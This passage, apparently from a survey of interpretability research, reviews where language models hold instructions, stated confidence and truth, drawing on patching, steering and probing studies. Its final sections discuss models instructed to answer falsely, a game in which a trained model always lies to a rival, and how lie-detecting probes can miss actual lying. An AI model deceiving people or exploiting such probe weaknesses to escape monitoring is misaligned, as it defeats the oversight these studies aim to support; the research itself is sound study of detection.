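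Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the model has by then copied the information it needs from the keyword's position to later tokens. That information may be the key, "fruit", or the value, "orange", if the model had already looked it up there. Both prompts contain the same pairs, so either would flip the answer. A donor prompt containing "fruit: lemon" could distinguish them, since the answer would become "orange" if the vector carried the key and "lemon" if it carried the value.

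In one of the two-step tasks, the model has to select a field and return the first letter of its value, so "color: indigo" gives "i". The onset came at about the same depth as in the one-step tasks. If the model worked out the letter at the keyword before passing it on, the onset would probably have come later. This hints that at least the second step happens at other tokens, though the model may have had enough layers to do both steps at the keyword without delaying the onset.

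In the 8B model, swaps at the last prompt token had almost no effect before the onset and began to work shortly after it. Their flip rate peaked below that of keyword swaps, which Pola and Balasubramanian attribute to a weaker, compressed signal. A simpler explanation at middle depths is that the tokens between the keyword and the end of the prompt also carry information about the original keyword, which attention can still copy to the last token. Neither explanation works at the top of the network, so the lower peak remains puzzling. Because the model predicts from the last position alone, a swap after the final layer should give the donor's answer whenever the donor run did.

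A probe may still decode the keyword at its own position long after the other tokens have stopped using it. Pola and Balasubramanian trained no probes, but this is likely, because layers add to the residual stream and don't overwrite it. Steering the keyword's vector in those late layers would do nothing, which could wrongly suggest that the instruction doesn't affect the model's output. At the last prompt token, the risk is probing too early, before information from the instruction has reached that position.

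An instruction can also be present but too weak to determine what the model does. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers that tend to repeat the behaviour they learned in training, whatever object the user names. When they amplified the part of the vectors that marks the named object, without retraining, one controller's success rate on a set of picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%.

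### A question before or after a list

Word order determines which tokens can hold the decision. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, asked Llama-70B to pick an item of a given kind, such as a fruit, from a list. If the question follows the list, the causal mask prevents the items' vectors from depending on the question. The model then matches the items to the question at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, attend to the item that fits.

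Each of these heads compares a query vector from the current position with the keys of earlier tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the queries from a "find the fruit" prompt into a prompt to find a vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list 86.3% of the time. On questions the model had answered correctly, disabling 79 of these heads, under 2% of the model's total, reduced accuracy to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

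When the question came before the list, moving the queries into the prompt had almost no effect. The researchers suspected that, with the question first, the model marks each item as a match or a non-match as soon as it reads it. To test this, they replaced each item's vectors with vectors from runs that asked other questions, choosing the runs so that only one item was the right answer in its own run. They also replaced the vectors at the last two tokens with vectors from a run that asked yet another question. Doing this in the early to middle layers made the model consistently choose the item marked as a match, although neither the prompt's own question nor the one used for the last two tokens asked for it. The marks had little influence when the question came last.

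A probe for "this item matches" can therefore succeed at the items' tokens if the question comes first, but should perform at chance there if the question comes last.

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They asked three families of models for yes-or-no judgements on short texts, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and trained linear probes to predict the correct judgement. Moving or removing the instruction changed probe accuracy by at most 0.7 points on the text's own tokens, compared with 2.2 points on the output tokens. Preventing the text's tokens from attending to a preceding instruction lowered the models' accuracy by 4 points, while preventing all later tokens from attending to it lowered accuracy by 58 points.

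The 58 points probably overstate how much the judgement depends on the instruction. The instruction also tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no", and the scoring required an exact match, so a correct judgement in another form would fail. More importantly, whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't depend on the instruction, so a model can compute it without knowing the task, but it needs to know the question before it can mark an item as a match. Waldis and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the marks in the lists, and it provides little evidence about judgements that change with the instruction.

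### A question before or after an image

Vision-language models turn an image into hundreds of tokens and process them in the same sequence as the text. Putting the question before the image lets the model use the question while encoding the image, but leaves the question far from the answer. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared putting the question before and after the image in five models. Their main benchmark, NaturalBench, has groups of four image-question pairs, and a group counts only if the model gets all four right. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the largest gap, 17.5 points, and Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap.

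The question affects how the model encodes the image when the question comes first. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL one picture with two different questions and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of image vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. With the image first, the similarity was exactly 1 at every layer, because the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to later text. With the question first, it fell to 0.825 by the last layer.

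For each of 150 yes-or-no questions, they then applied the unembedding matrix to the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer to see which answer scored higher. The last column gives results for prompts that put the question both before and after the image.

| Measure in Qwen3-VL-8B | Question first | Question last | Question on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak attention to the question | 0.068 | 0.148 | 0.144 |
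| Final probability of the right answer | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Early commitment to a wrong answer | 41% | 2% | 17% |

The right answer's probability rose through the layers when the question came last, but stayed low when it came first. However, Abhinandan and colleagues had chosen these 150 questions because the model got them wrong with the question first and right with it last. This selection largely guarantees the gap in final probability and may exaggerate the other two differences. They acknowledge that the sizes of the differences are illustrative.

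They therefore ran an attention-blocking test on 250 questions chosen without regard to the model's answers. With the question last, blocking the last token's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking its attention to the image did not lower accuracy. With the question first, blocking the question had no significant effect, while blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The last token seems to rely on whichever part came second, perhaps because the tokens there already contain information from the first part. These results establish that the two orders use different routes, but not that the route causes the accuracy gap, since the orders were almost equally accurate on these 250 questions, at 57.6% and 58.8%.

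Other researchers have confirmed the gap. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found that three models scored 6 to 26 points higher when the image came first. When they replaced vectors in a question-first run with those from an image-first run, accuracy recovered sharply if the replacement was in a narrow band of middle layers, and hardly at all if it was in early layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found that putting the question first lowered the average score on 12 benchmarks by 2.1 to 6.3 points, in Gemma 3 models as well as Qwen2.5-VL.

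The evidence on repeating the question is mixed. With the question on both sides of the image, Qwen3-VL scored 35.0% on NaturalBench, the same within error as with the question last. On Winoground, a harder test of how words and images combine, it scored 37.5% with the question repeated and 31.8% with it last. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repeating the question recovered only about half of the loss on NaturalBench. Zhang and colleagues found that this format gave lower scores than plain image-first order in every model family they tested. Repeating the image as well, in the order image, question, image, question, raised the average score of each of their 12 models, though by at most 1.7 points.

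Zhang and colleagues also tested what the second image's tokens contain. They had the model answer from only those tokens and a short cue, with no direct access to the original image or question. The model recovered 81–103% of the accuracy that the ordinary prompt adds over the cue alone. In some models, even a blank or random image in the second image's place gave large gains, which mostly disappeared when its tokens could not attend to the earlier prompt. Tokens can therefore carry information about the answer even when their own content is irrelevant to it.

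### Word order and repetition in text

Text-only experiments show a similar effect of order. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 language models reading-comprehension questions with four answer options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, which is about the same as with no passage. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the lower score by only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to be the main cause.

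Ok and Lee attribute the 14.7-point accuracy gap between the two orders to the causal mask. If the options come first, their vectors cannot contain information from the passage, so the model has to compare options and passage at the last token. Replacing the options' vectors with those from a passage-first run raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2. Each intervention closes roughly half of the gap, so the explanation is probably right but incomplete. When the passage came first, blocking the options from attending to it reduced accuracy to 42.5%. This is well below the options-first score, so the blocking must disrupt more than the change of order does.

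Repeating the whole prompt lets each part of the second copy attend to every part of the original. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this in early 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened them in none. The gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped in 5 of 28 combinations, hurt in 1 and made no clear difference in 22. Written reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so it can already draw on every part. Partial repetition may also help. In *PARTREP* (2026), repeating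 only selected tokens raised accuracy on a science test from 79.8% to 81.4%.

*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found no significant benefit from asking a question three or five times, across five models and three question-answering datasets. The standard prompt already put the passage before the question, so the model had read the whole passage by the time it reached the first copy of the question. This fits with the smaller gains Leviathan and colleagues found when the original order was already favourable. But Shaier and colleagues also tried putting the question on both sides of the passage, which lets the model encode the passage with the question in view, and this didn't help either. Most models already scored above 90% on one dataset, which left little room for improvement, but there was plenty of room on the other two, where scores were roughly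 50–70%.

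## Stated confidence: an evaluation held at the newline after the answer

In the list experiments, the model marked an item as a match only if it had already read the question. Research on confidence suggests that models compute some other judgements before anyone asks for them. Developers often ask a language model to rate its confidence in an answer, because they cannot see the output probabilities of many commercial models. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the token position and layer where this rating originates.

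They compared two hypotheses about when the model evaluates its answer. Under just-in-time computation, it does so only when the prompt asks for a rating, at the last prompt token. Under cached retrieval, it does so as soon as the answer ends and stores the result in the residual stream at that position, and attention later copies the result to the last prompt token.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers, and trivia questions, of which it answered 77.4% correctly. After the model had answered, a second prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Shortened, with the two most important tokens in bold, the prompt looked like this:

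> Question: What is a hare's nest called? Answer: form **[newline]** Rate your confidence in this answer. Confidence**:**

The newline comes before the request for a rating, so the causal mask prevents the request from affecting the newline's vector. If the model evaluates answers only when asked, that vector may carry information about the answer but should not contain an evaluation of it. The last token of the answer also comes before the request, but its vector has to represent part of the answer, so changing it could change what the model is evaluating. For this reason, Kumaran and colleagues concentrated on the newline and the final colon, and used the token just after the newline as a control.

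### Changing the vector at the newline

The researchers computed a steering direction as the difference between the mean activations for 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". They used only trials with correct answers, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added the direction, or its reverse, at one position and layer.

For patching, they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the model's rating to the lowest class. They then restored the original vector at a single position and layer and measured how much of the lost confidence came back. For mean ablation, they left the answer intact and replaced one vector with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials.

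| Experiment | Newline | Final colon | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifts the rating, most in layers 21–25 | Shifts the rating, most in layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24.3% recovery at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery, after layer 30 | −1.4% recovery at layer 25 |
| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 | No effect |
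| Swaps between trials | Rating moves towards the donor's, most at layer 26 | Same, in later layers | No effect |

The swaps are the most specific test. Kumaran and colleagues put the newline vector from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, and vice versa. They compared this with swaps between trials at the same confidence level, which also bring in a vector from a different question. The rating moved towards the donor trial's confidence level. If the newline carried only the content of the answer, both kinds of swap should have disrupted the rating equally.

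The swaps don't show which property of the donor caused the shift. Questions that the model answers with high confidence probably tend to concern familiar subjects, so a vector that encoded only familiarity could produce the same shift. Better evidence against the familiarity explanation comes from the colon just before the answer, where the model has access to the whole question but none of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found much less information about the rating there, and neither steering nor ablating that colon affected the rating. So the signal at the newline seems to depend largely on the answer.

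Kumaran and colleagues also argue that their interventions kept the vectors within the range the model normally produces. Their measurements support this for the weaker steering but not for the stronger. At layer 25, newline vectors from different trials typically have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, while vectors changed by the stronger steering had a similarity of 0.992–0.994 with their originals. But an equally large change at the control token did not affect the rating, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the steering's effect.

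The partial recovery after patching is harder to interpret. Restoring the newline at one layer leaves the answer tokens corrupted, and the newline and later tokens can still attend to them in higher layers. The 24.3% recovery is therefore compatible with a larger role for the newline, but also with substantial contributions from other tokens.

### The route to the rating

In the full prompt, Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention from the final colon to the question and the answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to the control token. But blocking attention to the newline had no effect either, which seems to contradict cached retrieval.

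They attribute this to redundant routes through the prompt. More than a hundred instruction tokens lie between the newline and the colon, and any of them could attend to the newline and pass the information on. They tested this by blocking all later tokens from attending to the newline and, separately, by using a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
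|---|---|---|
| Short | Colon reading question and answer | about 10%, same as control |
| Short | Colon reading newline | about 21%, peaking at layers 30–36 |
| Short | Newline reading answer | about 20%, peaking at layers 22–28 |
| Full | All later tokens reading newline | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading last answer token | 50% |
| Full | Same, but newline may still read it | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading any answer token | 70% |
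| Full | Same, but newline may still read them | 40% |

Each test with the short prompt blocked 12 consecutive layers, so each layer number marks the centre of a fairly wide window. The order still fits cached retrieval, with information passing from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

The results make a fresh evaluation at the colon unlikely, but they don't rule out all just-in-time computation, although Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they do. The routes are redundant, and if the instruction tokens can pass on what the newline stores, they can also read the answer directly and evaluate it after the request for a rating. The last row of the table suggests that direct reading matters. Preventing the other tokens from reading the answer changed 40% of ratings, even though the newline could still read all of it. Some of that change may be general disruption. The safest conclusion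 is that the stored evaluation influences the rating, possibly together with one made on demand.

### More than token probabilities

To test whether the newline simply stores how probable the model found its own words, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's stated ratings with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The average log-probability explained only 8.4% of the variation in the ratings, though it predicted whether an answer was correct slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.71.

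To measure what the newline adds, they predicted the rating from token probabilities alone and then from token probabilities and the newline's vector together. The increase in R² is the newline's unique contribution:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

The mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities, together with the values for the first and last tokens, gave an R² of 0.10 on held-out trials. Adding the newline's vector at layer 40 raised the R² by 0.38.

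This shows that the vector contains much more information about the rating than these probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but the regression would include anything that predicts the rating. The newline's contribution also peaks about 15 layers above the layer where interventions on it work best, a mismatch like the one Jiang found between decoding and deletion. Probes could also predict the rating at the control token, although changing that token had no effect. As with the quotient in the base-digit model, decodability alone would have wrongly suggested that the output depended on it.

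### Correctness or willingness to commit

A later experiment by the same lead researcher suggests that the stored signal is more closely related to the model's later behaviour than to its accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. A separate prompt then let them commit to the answer by giving it to a fictitious user or abstain by saying "I don't know".

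Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's vector just after the answer, using a prompt that did not mention abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94 at layer 38, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Part of this gap is expected, because the model computes the decision itself, while correctness depends on facts it may not have.

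The ratings also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across eight models, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. What remained predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

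The part of the rating that goes beyond token probabilities therefore seems to reflect the model's tendency to commit to its answer, and may not be a richer evaluation of answer quality. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a compatible result in three other models, where the direction for stated confidence was orthogonal to the direction for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

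The vector at the newline does contain some information about errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether they were correct. It approved 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. A probe at the newline predicted which wrong answers the model would approve, with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the probe also weakly predicted whether the new one would be right (AUROC 0.614), while the model's stated confidence and output probabilities could not.

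The causal tests in this study measured *d*′, the gap in standard deviations between how readily the model approves right answers and wrong ones. Corrupting the answer tokens reduced *d*′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss, and restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of it.

But ablating the newline alone had almost no effect at any layer. Ablating the last answer token at layer 22 eliminated the model's ability to detect errors, and at layer 27 ablating both tokens reduced *d*′ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when only the answer token was ablated. The newline was therefore sufficient to restore much of the model's error detection but not necessary for it, because the last answer token carried the same signal. Ablating only one token at a time would not have revealed the newline's role.

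### Longer answers and written reasoning

The basic pattern at the newline held when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100 and when Kumaran and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had weaker effects in Qwen. In all these cases, effects at the newline appeared in earlier layers than those at the colon.

The trivia answers were usually only a few tokens long, and the prompt told the model not to reason before giving its rating. These conditions made the route easier to trace but leave open how much a single newline matters after a long answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested one model that writes out its reasoning, Magistral Small 24B. Patching and swapping the newline after its response still affected the rating, but ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the control token. Information about the rating increased during the reasoning, and the last reasoning token contained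 about as much of it as the newline did. The model could probably read the reasoning directly when the newline was ablated.

Reasoning can also improve the rating itself. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to write a long chain of thought before answering made the ratings much more informative, even for simple factual questions. A separate model that saw only the chain of thought could produce very similar ratings, which means that much of the information was in the text.

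The experiments are also limited because Gemma read its answer in a new prompt. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the newline's vector would be the same if the model had just written the answer. This is true only if all the preceding text is the same, but the text differed because the prompt that originally produced the answers put the rating instructions first. The experiments therefore show that the model evaluates an answer when reading it. They make it plausible that the model also does so while answering, but don't show this directly. The new prompt also began by telling the model that it had given the answer itself, and such framing can affect confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

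### Predicting success before the answer

Stated confidence was hard to decode before the answer, but a model's chance of success may be decodable from the question alone. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the chat-template tokens just before the model's response. They used validation data to choose the layer and token, and compared the probes with a text baseline that used weighted word counts. A selection of their results shows how much the probes' advantage over this baseline varies.

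| Model and task | Success rate | Probe AUROC | Text-baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

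On the programming tasks, word counts did nearly as well as the probe for the Qwen model and slightly better for the DeepSeek model.

For GPT-OSS, the probe got worse as the model reasoned more. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still there but harder to read linearly, since a nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at the highest reasoning level. But when they predicted the model's success rate over repeated attempts on a different set of maths problems, the nonlinear probe's rank correlation with the actual rate fell to 0.11, below the linear probe's 0.40. A simpler possibility is that success depends more on the reasoning the model is about to write, which no vector in the prompt can fully determine. The maths scores are also noisy, because they average three tests, one with only 30 questions.

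On the same problems, the probes ranked difficulty for human students (correlations of 0.83–0.87) much better than they ranked the model's own success rate (0.40–0.64). A probe for success might therefore be detecting what people find hard, but it must contain some information specific to the model, because it predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. Using the probes to choose a model for each problem, based on predicted success and cost, matched the accuracy of the best single model on one maths benchmark at about 70% lower cost. These results don't show that a model uses the signal when it answers.

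Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, instead asked models whether they could answer a question, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They corrupted the name of the question's subject, then restored the original vectors one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this best recovered the original judgement at about two-thirds of the model's depth. Earlier research found that factual recall is best restored at about one-third, so the judgement seems to form in later layers than those that retrieve the fact.

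When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, all seven became more accurate, but six became worse at predicting which questions they would get right. In Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC for these predictions fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Further training on making these predictions raised the AUROC above its original level while keeping most of the new knowledge. The signal therefore doesn't update automatically when the model's knowledge changes, and a monitor that relies on it should be checked again after fine-tuning.

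### Punctuation as a summary of the text before it

The newline after an answer may be part of a wider pattern in which models collect information about a stretch of text at the punctuation that ends it. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to a 2023 study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that punctuation marks gathered the sentiment of earlier words. This pattern is also a reason to place probes at the ends of sentences. A full stop has little meaning of its own to represent, and the causal mask lets it attend to every word in the sentence, so it can summarise them.

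Chauhan and colleagues tested whether models depend on such summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they zeroed the vectors at the full stops and question mark and checked whether accuracy collapsed, which would show that those tokens were necessary. They then zeroed all the other vectors instead and checked whether accuracy held, which would show that the punctuation was sufficient.

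The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, but in only 1 of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them. This resembles the error-detection result in the much larger Gemma 3, where the newline could restore the signal but was not necessary.

Even the GPT-2 result only weakly supports the idea of summaries. The question mark is the last token in the example prompts, and the model has to assemble its answer there anyway, so it is unsurprising that this token matters in the last five layers. Full stops within the text are a better test. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a full stop after a different fact, such as "Ben is purple", and asked about that fact. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the new fact rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell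 back to 20%. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had almost no effect in Gemma.

In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, replacing the first sentence's full stop worked best at about the layer where replacing the rest of the sentence stopped working. This suggests that information moved from the rest of the sentence to the full stop. Later tokens may then have copied it, as they did with the keyword in the instruction experiments, which would explain why the effect of replacing the full stop fell quickly after that layer.

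Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 relies more on punctuation because it is small and has a short context window. They call this speculative, and a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways is not enough to confirm it or rule it out. Setting vectors to zero also had odd effects. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when they kept only the question mark's vector, but low when they zeroed only the full stops' vectors. They propose that the other tokens dilute the question mark's signal. The zeroing itself may also disrupt the network, in which case these tests overstate how necessary the full stops are.

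## True or false: which parts of a probe drive the answer

Researchers also usually look at the full stop to find out whether a model represents a statement as true. They train a linear probe, called a truth probe, to tell true from false using the vectors at the final full stops of statements known to be one or the other, such as "The city of Paris is in France."

### Where truth becomes readable

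In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained such probes at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4–10 they ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, so they were not detecting truth. One would expect this if the early vectors show whether the city and country belong together but don't yet combine this with "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on the plain statements worked on the negated ones too.

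Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models represent truth along two directions, a general one and one whose sign reverses when the statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates at layer 7, the two are about equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominates after that. The truth of arithmetic statements, such as "37 + 15 = 52", became decodable only in later layers, presumably because the model has to calculate the answer before it can check it.

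The direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the new probe's direction was almost orthogonal to the old one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly reports that a probe trained on bare statements can do poorly in chat conversations.

### Truth, instruction and output

A truth probe might detect whether the statement is true, which answer the prompt asks for, or which answer the model is about to give. All three normally match, so researchers separate them by telling the model to answer falsely.

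In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under a neutral, a truthful and a deceptive prompt, the last of which told them to assess the statement incorrectly. They trained probes at the last prompt token to predict the answer the prompt called for. Probe accuracy on simple statements peaked near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, about halfway through each model, and the probes could predict the answer under all three prompts.

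Under the deceptive prompt, however, the requested answer is always the opposite of the truth. Probes trained on the two labels learn the same boundary with opposite signs, so their accuracy can't show whether the model represents the truth or the requested answer. Long and colleagues argue that the model preserves the facts and switches its answer in later layers. They reason that one boundary predicts the requested answer under every prompt, but they trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the boundaries may differ.

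The models also didn't always follow the deceptive prompt. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97% of affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one, while Mistral-7B fell only from 96% to 92%. Under the deceptive prompt, Gemma-2-9B mislabelled most affirmative statements but still labelled 44% of negated ones correctly. A probe for the requested answer therefore can't be assumed to predict the model's actual output.

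*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separated the labels more carefully with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers in a code of two letters that changes on every trial, so the prescribed answer is not tied to a particular token. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same when an ally asks and opposite when a rival asks.

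One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning, lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low AUROC does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, though, and it may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. When an instructed version of Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the bit was readable only by layer 24, compared with layer 4 when the prompt gave it directly.

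Other lie detectors use the instruction as the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes that take the same statement after an honest or a dishonest system prompt and predict which prompt preceded it. The paper discards the last five tokens of the response to keep the probe from relying on whether the statement is true. Such a probe may detect an instruction to lie without detecting whether the model lied.

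In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to play a dishonest person, and labelled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for meeting expectations near 1. Their ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither truth nor expectations consistently. A probe trained on all the study's datasets together did well on each.

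### Splitting the probe into features

Even a probe with the right label may give weight to information that has no effect on the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B, using the deceptive prompt from Long and colleagues. Their probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, measured at the last prompt token in layer 20. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

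They split this direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands (16,384 here). Each feature *i* has a fixed direction *d* and an activation *f*, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a particular vector. The probe's score is then approximately a sum over features:

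$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by alignment and by influence. Alignment is the size of *w*·*d*, the weight the probe gives to a feature. Influence is how steeply the model's True/False margin (its score for "True" minus its score for "False") changes when the feature's activation changes slightly.

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100. This overlap is far above chance, which would give less than one shared feature in the top 100, but most of the probe's heavily weighted features were not among the most influential.

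The researchers then removed features from the layer-20 vector by subtracting *f* times *d* for each one, and let the model continue. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's score, however, shifted more when they removed the probe-only features (a relative 0.24) than when they removed the shared ones (0.05).

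The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from broken output. When the features were ranked on half the statements and tested on the other half, the flip rates were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The order matches the main result, but the gap between shared and probe-only features is much smaller.

A comparison of other sets, each with 16 features, helps explain the difference.

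| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest influence | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The first set comes from a procedure that uses both activation and alignment. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing to a statement's score if it is inactive, while one with a modest weight can contribute a lot if it is strongly active. The influence ranking has a similar weakness, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing, even if the margin is highly sensitive to that feature.

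Removing the 16 features in the top row changed both the probe's output and the model's answers more than removing any other set, so features that strongly affect the probe can also strongly affect the model. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, about as many as removing these 16 features. The direction therefore has a causal effect on the output, but many of the features with the largest weights in it contribute little to that effect. Probe weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses, although the probe is informative when combined with the activations.

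### Why the flips run from "True" to "False"

Almost all the flips went from "True" to "False". In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers in that direction and only 4 in the other. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them lowers the margin.

The model's original answers also explain much of the imbalance. Before the removal, it answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were few "False" answers to flip. The removal changed 86 (12%) of the "True" answers and 4 (4%) of the "False" ones. The difference in percentages still supports the researchers' explanation, but it is a much weaker asymmetry than the one in the raw counts.

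The model's accuracy under the deceptive prompt fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Removing part of the truth direction therefore made the model slightly more likely to follow the instruction to answer incorrectly, not more honest.

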